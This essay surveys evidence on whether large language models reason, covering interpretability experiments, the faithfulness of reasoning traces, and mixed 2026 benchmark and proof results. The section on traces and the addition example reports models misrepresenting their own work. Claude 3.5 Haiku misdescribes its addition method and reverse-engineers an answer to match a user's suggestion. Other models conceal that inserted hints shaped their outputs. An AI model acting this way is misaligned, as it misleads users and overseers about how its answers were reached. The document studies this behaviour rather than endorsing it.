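Researchers often start with a probe, a simple classifier that they train to read some fact from a network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes a text. A probe might learn to tell whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Millière and Buckner stress that a probe's success shows only that the information is present, since the model may never use it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes as expected.

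In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examine how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised this answer, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas. To test this, they suppressed the activity they had identified with Texas and added activity that represented California in a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". An intermediate step about the state therefore contributes to the answer, though they also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

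The method can also diagnose errors. In an example from Millière and Buckner, a model gives a singular subject a plural verb. If a probe decodes "plural" from the activations, and changing only that information produces the right verb, the error probably came from the model's information about the subject, not its grasp of agreement.

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, used causal intervention on the network that reads programs. Each program has 17 lines, with assignments such as "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q", and the last line asks for the value of one variable. Finding that value can require following up to four assignments while ignoring others that lead nowhere. At first the network guessed digits and was right about 12% of the time. Its accuracy jumped to 56% when it learned to answer with the number on the first or second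 line, which was often correct. Much later, its accuracy rose above 99%.

To see how the finished network worked, Wu and colleagues ran it on pairs of programs that differed only in the starting number, and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying at certain places made the network answer with the other program's number, and those places followed the chain of assignments. Swapping only the part of the activations that encoded numbers had the predicted effect 92% of the time, and swapping only the part that encoded variable names did so 87% of the time. A procedure that handles names and values separately can work the same way whatever the values are, which is what Shea's test requires. The account is incomplete because Wu and colleagues lost track of the number partway along the longest chains, though the network still got those programs right.

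The network also kept one of its shortcuts, unlike the network that lost its memorised answers after learning modular addition. When a program's first line contained the answer, it mostly copied the number from there, and it used the general procedure only when the shortcut would have failed. A correct answer to such a program is therefore poor evidence that the network has a general procedure, even though it does have one.

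Othello-GPT learned only from lists of moves, but Millière and Buckner describe how probes could read the state of the board from its activations. When researchers changed the activations to flip one square, the network chose a move that was legal on the altered board. Later work found that the network relies on what Millière and Buckner call a "bag of heuristics", a large set of local and sometimes conflicting rules that together are nearly always right. One unit, for example, responds when a disc lands on A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and pushes the network towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. It doesn't respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. The researchers couldn't rule out that the network also has a compact method. An intervention can therefore show that a network uses an accurate picture of the board without showing how it builds that picture.

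### A syllogism circuit and its rivals

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for a general procedure in GPT-2 Medium, an early model that, unlike those two networks, learned from ordinary language. They gave it arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and checked whether it gave C a higher probability than B. Then they searched for the circuit responsible. Early in the network, some components favour B because the text already contains "All A are B". A later component responds to the repetition of B and lowers its probability, and others carry C forward to the end.

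Performance fell when Kim and colleagues disabled this circuit, and recovered fully when they instead disabled all the other components of the same type. The circuit also worked with numbers in place of letters and "each" in place of "all". With real words, the circuit was still necessary. It was enough on its own when the premises were true, as in an argument that men are mortal, but not when they were false, as in "All people are blond". Changing the subject of such an argument, for example from pilots to another group, should make no difference to what follows. The change barely affected the model's preference for the right answer when the arguments used letters, but greatly weakened it when they used words.

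Millière and Buckner take this study as evidence that world knowledge can override a general circuit. The dependence on the subject supports their interpretation, but the result for false premises is harder to interpret. The circuit alone did worse than the whole network, whereas it should have done better if other parts of the network had simply been overriding it. This suggests that the circuit also depended on those parts, although disabling so many components may itself do damage.

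The circuit's range was limited too. GPT-2 Medium completed only 67% of these arguments correctly. It scored below 60% on 11 of the 15 valid forms of syllogism that Kim and colleagues tried, including 4% on one. They conclude that language models learn mechanisms that transfer between kinds of argument but do not involve abstract logical principles.

Larger models provide better evidence of a blocked ability. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* tested ten models with 4 to 32 billion weights. When Qwen2.5-32B answered immediately, it recognised every valid syllogism with a true conclusion, but only 61% of the valid ones with false conclusions, such as "Some dogs are cats". The researchers took the model's average activations when it judged arguments valid and subtracted the average when it judged them invalid. They did the same for statements it judged true and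 false. The two differences were similar, and adding the truth difference to the model's activations could make it call an invalid argument valid. An adjustment that separated the two differences reduced the bias and made the models more accurate, as one would expect if belief had been interfering with an ability to judge validity.

The overlap can't be the whole cause of the bias, though. Having the models write out their reasoning greatly reduced the bias, and almost removed it in Qwen3-14B, but the overlap persisted.

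### Adding without carrying

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel processes. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other works out the last digit, using something like a memorised table in which 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it instead described the method taught in schools, writing that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

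Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model misdescribes how it adds because it learned to describe addition from explanations in its training data and learned separately how to add. The false description is a reason to distrust the model's accounts of its own methods, but not to think it can't add.

The method is also more general than a memorised list of sums. The activity for 6 plus 9 appeared when the model predicted the end time of an astronomical measurement, and again when it predicted the year of a journal's volume 36. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced that activity with the activity for 9 plus 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

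Rejecting this as addition because people don't add that way is an example of what Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a method unlike ours can't be general. They consider the objection that human cognition is the only appropriate standard, because humans are our only indisputable example of thinking with language and LLMs learn from human text. They reply that human abilities are a sensible place to start looking but should not set the requirements. They also want evidence to be able to settle the question. If a capacity were defined partly by how brains carry it out, no computer could have it, whatever the computer did.

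This is a good reply to anyone who builds human methods into the definition. A more careful deflationist could say that we have long experience of people extending school arithmetic to new cases, but none with an unfamiliar method. That is a reason to test the method, as the journal example does. The example doesn't show how Claude 3.5 Haiku would handle much longer numbers, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro gave erratic results. But Othello-GPT's rules are a problem because each works in only one part of the board, which would also limit a person who played by them.

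### Whether written steps are evidence

Reasoning traces seem to offer an easier way to see how a model works, because anyone can read them. Millière and Buckner observe that when people write out a proof, they rely on each step to work out the next. A model may use its trace like this, or it may reach the answer some other way.

Claude 3.5 Haiku let the user's suggested answer change its working in one problem but not in another. When it had to find the square root of 64, it wrote 8 whatever final answer the user suggested. In the other problem, it had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user suggested that the result was 4. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 and presenting 0.8 as the cosine.

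Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object even to the name "reasoning traces", because it implies that the text resembles the steps a person might take and lets users see the model's thinking. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) provide some of the evidence for this scepticism in *Beyond Semantics*. They trained transformers to find paths through mazes, using examples that included every step of a standard search algorithm, so that a program could check the models' traces. One model solved 80% of new mazes of the type it had trained on, and 98% of those solutions had valid traces. Another model solved only 16% of the hardest group of problems, which were longer than any in its training, and about half of those solutions had valid traces.

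Valmeekam and colleagues paired each maze in the training data with the trace for a different maze. A model trained on these mismatched pairs never wrote a valid trace, but it solved 83% of the new mazes, compared with 10% for a model trained without traces. On an unfamiliar type of maze, the model trained on mismatched traces solved 95%, while the one trained on correct traces solved 62%. Rewarding one model for right answers raised its accuracy from 56% to 89%, but the share of its correct solutions with valid traces fell from 81% to 43%.

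So a trace can improve a model's answers without being a correct derivation of them. This doesn't show that models in general ignore the content of their traces. A model trained on irrelevant traces may learn to use them only for extra computation, while one trained on correct traces may depend on their content.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a later study co-authored by Kambhampati, suggests that the content of traces can matter a good deal. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues trained small models on arithmetic word problems with up to 15 operations. Models trained on mismatched traces got about 82% right within that range, mostly by solving the short problems. On longer problems, they did little better than a program that always answered zero. The model trained on correct traces got 58% right on the longest problems, though 31.6% of those correct answers had invalid traces.

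Some of those traces may be less faulty than "invalid" suggests, because the checking program rejects a step that uses the wrong quantity even if it happens to equal the right one. In another test, Puduppully and colleagues shuffled a tenth of the tokens in the training traces. The resulting model was about as accurate as before, but none of its traces passed the check. A lightly scrambled derivation may still contain most of the information the model needs. Puduppully and colleagues conclude only that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the model.

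In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) give more direct evidence that models use their written steps. They had Qwen3-4B follow chains of made-up facts and write down each step. Then they replaced the activations at one written step with activations from a run in which that step had a different result. If the model was using the step, its final answer should have changed to one particular alternative, and 77% of the time it did. The same replacement at a random position had this effect 11% of the time. Even changing the original fact in the prompt had this effect only 83% of the time, so the written steps had nearly as much influence as the method could detect. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, replacing a step's activations had this effect 68% of the time for two-step chains and 30% for six-step chains.

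Editing the text of a step, the more common test, changed Qwen3-4B's answer 88% of the time. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane argue that this overstates the step's importance, because the model may just be rereading a transcript that has become inconsistent. But rereading is an obvious way for a model to use its written steps, so some of the difference between the two methods' results may be influence that their method missed.

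*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) applies the same approach to larger models, inserting hints into the traces of three models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. The hints affected the models' outputs, but the models did not disclose that influence.

Some sentences in a trace may not affect the model's answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) presents a test in which researchers cut a trace off after each sentence and ask the model for its answer. If the model is already confident of the answer it will finally give, the remaining sentences may contribute nothing to it. They could still be useful as a check, as when someone goes back over a sum and finds it correct.

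A trace can also be judged as a piece of work. If a model writes a correct proof of a new theorem, the proof is evidence of mathematical competence even if the model's internal process looked nothing like it. A right answer is weaker evidence when its derivation is faulty, and the more easily the model could have reached the answer some other way, such as by guessing zero, the weaker it is.

### From a circuit to a claim about reasoning

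Most of this evidence comes from small models. The network that tracks variables has about 38 million weights and does only that task, and the maze and word-problem models are also small and specialised. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a commercial product, but it dates from October 2024, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases are among the successes, so they may make the model's workings seem more orderly than they are. Researchers therefore know far more about how a small network follows an assignment such as "z = q" than about how the strongest models of 2026 prove theorems.

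Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can identify a circuit that contributes little to what the network does, and can project human ways of thinking onto it. Lindsey and colleagues reduced these risks by choosing labels such as "Texas" before they measured the effects of changing the labeled activity. They had traced the model's steps in a more readable approximation, so they also made those changes in the original model.

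Even someone who understood a circuit completely would need an account of reasoning to say whether it reasons. The syllogism circuit works for any letters, so it is arguably a general procedure in Shea's sense. It less clearly meets Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's requirement of applying a rule to the structure of the premises, since it works by suppressing a repeated term, and Boghossian would not count it as reasoning at all. Millière and Buckner leave open whether even the variable-tracking procedure is a bare inferential transition, because its internal representations may not have sentence-like parts.

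Millière and Rathkopf expect our concepts of cognitive capacities to change as researchers learn more about LLMs, and perhaps to end up quite different from the ones we started with. Some revision is reasonable, as it is in other sciences. But if someone redefines reasoning to fit each new circuit that researchers discover, those circuits can't be evidence that LLMs reason.

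## Mixed records and how to weigh them

Nobody can yet trace how the strongest models prove theorems, so any judgment about whether they reason has to rest mostly on what they get right and wrong. By December 2026, these models had produced proofs of some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but some released that year had also failed questions that take most people about a minute.

### The record in late 2026

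In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote the full result in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes the proof as about 17 million lines of code with no paper to explain them. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day. Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

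Announcements like these don't reveal how often models try such problems and fail, but two tests from 2026 give a better idea. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that the best model solved six or seven of the ten research-level problems in the second round of a test called First Proof. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 open problems from the list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), despite its near-perfect score on FrontierMath's top tier, and the other four models solved none. Solving even two open problems is remarkable, but the low success rate suggests that the famous proofs are less typical than they seemed.

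The failures on easy questions should also be compared with human performance. On the DeepMind test, Kelly and colleagues had four people try the original question in each family, and dropped the family if more than one of them got it wrong. People answered the remaining questions correctly 90.8% of the time. The top five models did better on a single try, though their scores also include the variants. The models look worse when a family counts as passed only if all 16 answers are right, four to each question. But a person with a 90.8% chance of being right on each try, independent of the others, would get all 16 right only 21% of the time. Real people would probably do better, since someone who gets an easy question right once will usually get it right again.

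The gap is much wider for pictures that people have to look over several times. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao et al., 2026) tested models on tasks such as following a rope through a tangle and listing the labeled points along it. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 solved 9 of the 85 tasks (10.6%) and Claude Fable 5 solved 3 (3.5%). OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, but these two were capable at the time, and Fable 5 led most leaderboards for reasoning and coding.

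Models also fail at harder work. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) set 56 physics research tasks, and the best system, Claude Opus 5.5 working as an agent, succeeded in 46 of 168 attempts. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is a reviewer's impression, but it matches much of the feedback he collected.

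A few of the recorded failures come from faults in the tests. Experts who re-graded models' answers for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found broken evaluations, and found that the models were close to the maximum score on leading benchmarks.

### When easy and hard tasks come apart

People who think LLMs reason would expect them to prove new theorems eventually, while people who think they match patterns would expect them to get easy questions wrong. Each side therefore predicted half of the record and has to explain away the other half. The successes are far too good to be luck, so the record isn't catastrophic.

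People who can do a hard task can nearly always do an easy one, so when someone's record is mixed, we discount either the failure or the success. If someone with a doctorate in mathematics miscounted four mugs, we would assume they hadn't looked properly. If someone who couldn't count handed in a proof of a famous conjecture, we would assume they had copied it. Inflationists tend to treat LLMs like the mathematician and deflationists tend to treat them like the copyist, but neither approach is safe if LLMs that can do the hard task often can't do the easy one.

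Many researchers now think that a model's success on one problem doesn't reliably predict its success on similar ones. In The Yale Review, Mitchell uses the term "jagged intelligence" for this mix of excellent performance and surprising failure, and contrasts models with people, whose skill at one thing often predicts their skill at related things. Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

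Mineault and colleagues propose that the cause is the training data, which consist mostly of what people have written and done and seldom include the thinking behind it. Models therefore learn little about abilities that leave few traces, such as monitoring one's own work and changing plans when it goes badly. If this is right, what is hard for models depends on what people leave out of their writing, much of which is easy for people.

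### Successes as proof, errors as blind spots

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that current LLMs have general intelligence. According to Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, they mean strong performance across many fields, including mathematics, language and practical reasoning. They look for three increasingly demanding levels of evidence: ordinary conversation, expert work such as gold-medal results at mathematical olympiads, and revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. They held that leading models had reached the first two levels. The proofs from later in the year are at least candidates for the third.

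On this view, errors are blind spots of a kind that every intelligent being has. Chen and colleagues point out that people are intelligent despite their false memories and cognitive biases. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their argument that when we judge other people's intelligence, "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads". We go by what people say and do, and Chen and colleagues want us to judge machines the same way.

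The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects, in the comments on that post, that a large enough look-up table could produce all the right answers with no intelligence. Behaviour is good evidence of intelligence in people partly because we know a human brain produced it. Maudlin argues that how a machine came about is relevant evidence, so considering it isn't bias. This is a strong objection to defining intelligence by outputs, but a weaker one to an argument from the proofs, because nobody could have put a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a table before someone had found one.

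Cappelen and Dever's holism also supports the idea of blind spots, because it treats capacities such as answering and believing as a network. A model that has helped to answer a question as hard as Riemann's would already have a good part of the network, and miscounting some mugs wouldn't take that away. But we learned these links from people. In people, proving theorems also goes with being able to count, and the mixed record suggests that this link can fail in LLMs. A holist therefore has to explain why the link from answering to believing is less likely to fail. A holist could reply that this link is part of what the words mean, whereas the link between proving and counting is only a fact about human beings.

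### Errors as a discount on the successes

Mitchell describes a neural network from 2018 that was highly accurate at judging whether skin lesions were malignant. The network was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture, because photographs of malignant lesions often included one. Once we know this, we think less of even the network's correct diagnoses. Deflationists think that strange errors should lower our opinion of LLMs' successes in the same way.

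Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus use this kind of argument against Chen and colleagues in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs that contain people, even photographs they have never seen, but this doesn't show that they can reason flexibly about anything else. LLMs often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, the models stayed confident while people became more cautious. The three conclude that very different processes can produce the same answers. They reserve the term "general intelligence" for systems that cope reliably with new situations and pursue goals of their own.

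Their remarks about mathematics are out of date. They discuss Erdős problems that models had solved by early 2026, and attribute those solutions to rapid searching and recombining of known techniques. A ruler can correlate with malignancy, but it is hard to see what similar shortcut could explain the Riemann proof, because no surface feature would get a model through millions of lines that a computer checks step by step. A deflationist could suggest instead that Alpöge supplied the important ideas, or that the system kept trying until something passed the checker. Both suggestions are reasonable, but they need evidence about that particular proof, which miscounted mugs don't provide.

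In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro objects when critics accept that a machine performed well but then redescribe the performance as imitation or contamination, so that it never counts as evidence. Gilestro allows that such redescriptions are sometimes correct, but wants critics to name in advance a test that would change their minds. Someone should be able to run the test, and passing it should also count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus partly meet this demand, since they ask whether a system copes with new situations, which researchers can test. But they also dismiss solutions that don't involve "genuinely novel" strategies, without explaining how new a strategy would have to be.

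### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think much of this argument wrongly assumes that every system has a place on a single scale from less to more intelligent. If there were such a scale, mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle might show that a system was nowhere near the human level. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. There are countless goals and environments and no principled way to weight them, so one formula might give a system a score of 3.56 and an equally plausible one a very different score.

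Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence". They expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman insight with errors that few people would make, sometimes within a single field. An intelligence that acts as we do but by different means is outwardly familiar without being inwardly familiar. They conclude that a bizarre failure on one task doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, nor does a high score on an IQ test show that it has broad abilities.

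This is good advice about single results, but it doesn't settle whether a model reasons. A system could achieve many goals in many environments by using a vast number of narrow rules. It would be strangely intelligent but lack the general procedures that Shea's test requires. Strange intelligence is also compatible with almost any uneven record, so explaining why a model can prove a theorem but can't follow a rope requires a more specific hypothesis about that model.

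### Dividing reasoning into parts

The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to the question that Chen and colleagues ask on the grounds that human-level intelligence is a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. One could treat reasoning the same way and ask separately whether a model can construct a proof, supply an unstated premise, and notice that its own argument is circular. A model might be excellent at constructing proofs but bad at noticing circularity. On this view, those findings would fully describe the case, and there would be no further question about whether the model *really* reasons.

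Modest inflationists should find this approach easy to accept, since they already ascribe mental states one at a time, starting with the least demanding. But we still have to define each ability before we see the results. Otherwise, if a model counts mugs correctly except when there is steam, we could credit it with the ability to "count mugs without steam", which only restates the results.

Others may say that the question has no answer. We developed the word "reasoning" for beings that mostly have these abilities together, and its past use may not determine whether it applies to something that has only some of them. That could be true of some models, but it is easy to conclude this too soon, because often we lack a fact about the model, such as whether it detected the steam, that deciding how to use the word would not supply.

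### When ten failures count as one

Suppose a model fails ten easy questions, and each failure is five times as probable if the model doesn't reason as it is if the model does. If the failures are independent, we can multiply these likelihood ratios:

$$5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$$

Someone who started with even odds should now think it almost ten million to one that the model doesn't reason.

Now suppose all ten questions involve pictures of tangled ropes. A model that reasons has a 0.2 probability of being unable to make out such pictures, in which case it fails all ten questions, and otherwise it passes them all. A model that doesn't reason fails all ten. The ten failures are then 1/0.2, or five, times as probable without reasoning as with it. A single failure would be equally strong evidence. If the ten failures came from three independent causes, each with a probability of 0.2, the ratio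 would be 5 × 5 × 5, or 125.

Successes can overlap in the same way, for example when a model solves ten problems with one technique. But even independent evidence is hard to interpret when it is mixed. Ten independent successes that each favour reasoning by 5 to 1 would cancel the ten failures and bring us back to even odds. The record would still be informative, because it is very improbable on both hypotheses, which suggests that we have left out a better one. A reasoner would hardly ever fail so often at easy questions, and a pattern matcher would hardly ever succeed so often at hard ones.

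### A procedure that is sometimes overridden

The experiments on smaller models suggest that the model may have a general procedure that something else in it sometimes overrides. Suppose the whole mixed record has a probability of 0.4 if this is true, 0.02 if the model has a general procedure that nothing overrides, and 0.01 if it only matches patterns. The record then favours the first explanation by 20 to 1 over the second and by 40 to 1 over the third.

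Each hypothesis's final probability also depends on its starting probability. The table shows the final probabilities for three sets of starting probabilities. In each set, the two rival hypotheses start out equally probable.

| Hypothesis | Probability of the record | Final probability if all three start equal | If the overridden procedure starts at 0.1 | If it starts at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
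| Overridden procedure | 0.4 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Unimpeded reasoner | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Pattern matcher | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

Someone who at first thought an overridden procedure rather unlikely should now favour it. Someone who gave it only a 2% chance should now take it much more seriously, but still think the unimpeded reasoner slightly more probable.

### What the numbers hide

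The 0.4 is the most doubtful figure. "Sometimes overridden" fits almost any mixture of successes and failures, and a hypothesis that broad can't make any particular record very probable. If it allows for fifty patterns of failure and gives no reason to expect one more than another, its 0.4 has to be divided among all fifty, which leaves 0.008 for the pattern we observed. That is lower than either rival's figure, if those figures already refer to that pattern. To justify a figure like 0.4, a defender has to say what does the overriding and when.

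The calculation compares only the hypotheses that someone has thought to include, and deflationists can also improve on the crude pattern matcher in the table. A model with an enormous collection of narrow rules, like Othello-GPT's but covering much of mathematics, might also prove theorems and make errors wherever the rules left a gap. If the record had a probability of 0.3 under that hypothesis, the overridden procedure would be ahead by only 4 to 3.

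The record is also not a fair sample. Kelly and colleagues picked questions that some model had failed and required the failure to look "logically absurd". Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's remark about AI's results in mathematics that "successes are announced and failures are not". When people seek out the most absurd errors and publicise the most impressive proofs, even a good reasoner that gets one easy question in fifty wrong will seem to have a very uneven record. The 0.02 for the unimpeded reasoner may therefore be much too low.

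The successes and failures also come from different systems. The Riemann proof came from Claude working with an expert mathematician and a proof checker. Fable 5 answered each question about a picture alone, in one attempt and without tools. A checker greatly helps a system that makes occasional mistakes, because the system can find out that a step is wrong and try again. This difference in working conditions may explain some of the contrast between proofs and ropes.

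We can't determine from the calculation whether a model with an overridden procedure reasons. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account it could, since interference doesn't count against having a rule. Someone deciding whether to rely on the model might use a stricter standard and disagree, even if they accept every number in the table.

### Questions to ask of a mixed record

Getting better numbers would require closer study of the failures and successes. The first thing to establish is whether the failures share a cause, because ten failures with the same cause can count as one. GPT-5.5 failed 76 of the picture tasks, and Zhang and colleagues trace such failures to one bottleneck. The model encodes the picture once and doesn't seem able to go back to it properly as its reasoning develops. If they are right, the 76 failures count for little more than one. Letting models reason for longer barely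 helped. Agents that could write their own image-analysis programs did better, solving between 24.7% and 50.6% of the tasks, but they often failed to detect when the programs went wrong. That looks like a second problem that has less to do with vision.

Failures also differ in how central they are to reasoning. Physicists reviewed all 168 attempts recorded in *FrontierPhysics* and concluded that the main weakness was a lack of rigorous thinking. For example, agents sometimes confirmed a result by a method that already assumed it. Missing expert intuition came next, ahead of gaps in knowledge and mistakes in carrying out the work. Lapses in rigor count against the models more directly than a misread picture does, because almost everyone would agree that reasoning includes checking whether a conclusion is supported. But people also argue in circles, and the tasks were at research level, so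 the finding is better evidence that the agents reason carelessly than that they don't reason.

The failures may also be regular, and repeating a question is an easy way to find out. Kelly and colleagues put each question to each model six times. A model that always gets one of the four variants wrong and the other three right scores 75% on the family, and so does a model that scatters six mistakes across all four variants. In the first case, some feature of that variant probably causes the failure. Anyone who thinks an override is responsible should be able to identify that feature and predict which new questions the model will get wrong.

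If a procedure is only overridden, the model should sometimes recover by noticing the mistake or trying another approach. In a discouraging example from Mineault and colleagues, Claude Code was building an application for practising chess endgames and kept producing invalid positions by the same method, although it had already imported a chess library that could have checked them.

They also measured recovery indirectly, by comparing two lengths of task, in terms of how long the task takes a person. One is the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, and the other is the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. If the risk of a fatal mistake stays the same throughout a task, the 80% length should be about 0.32 of the 50% length, because

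$$\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32$$

A lower ratio means the risk falls as the task goes on, as it would if the model could find and repair its mistakes. GPT-3.5 was close to the constant-risk figure, models from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos have ratios of about 0.2, and people have a ratio of 0.04. From GPT-4 to Mythos, the 50% length grew from 4 minutes to 16 hours, so models became far less likely to make a fatal mistake at any given point but hardly any better at recovering from mistakes. However, the ratio doesn't measure only recovery, because it will also be low if tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty.

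The successes deserve the same scrutiny, and the main question about them is how new they were. Pattern matching is a poor explanation of a proof only if the training data contained nothing close to it. Adamczewski and Bloom, following Tao, describe a range of cases. At one end, the model reproduces a solution already in the literature. Towards the other, it combines known results in a way that would count as research if a mathematician did it. The Navier–Stokes solution had some public groundwork, since Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, working on related problems at the same time, built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had begun.

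LLMs have found proofs of difficult statements, so Gowers rejects the idea that they are just especially good at finding counterexamples, which might require little more than trying many candidates. But he doubts that they are better than people at every aspect of mathematics, because they are so much faster that, if they were also better, they would have produced a huge number of results by now.

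The two Erdős problems that GPT-6 Astra solved are less famous than the Riemann hypothesis but in some ways better evidence. Bloom had chosen the problems in advance, the model worked without human guidance, and Adamczewski and Bloom reported every failure as well as the successes. But they acknowledge that using a fixed list can't rule out that part of a solution was already in the literature.
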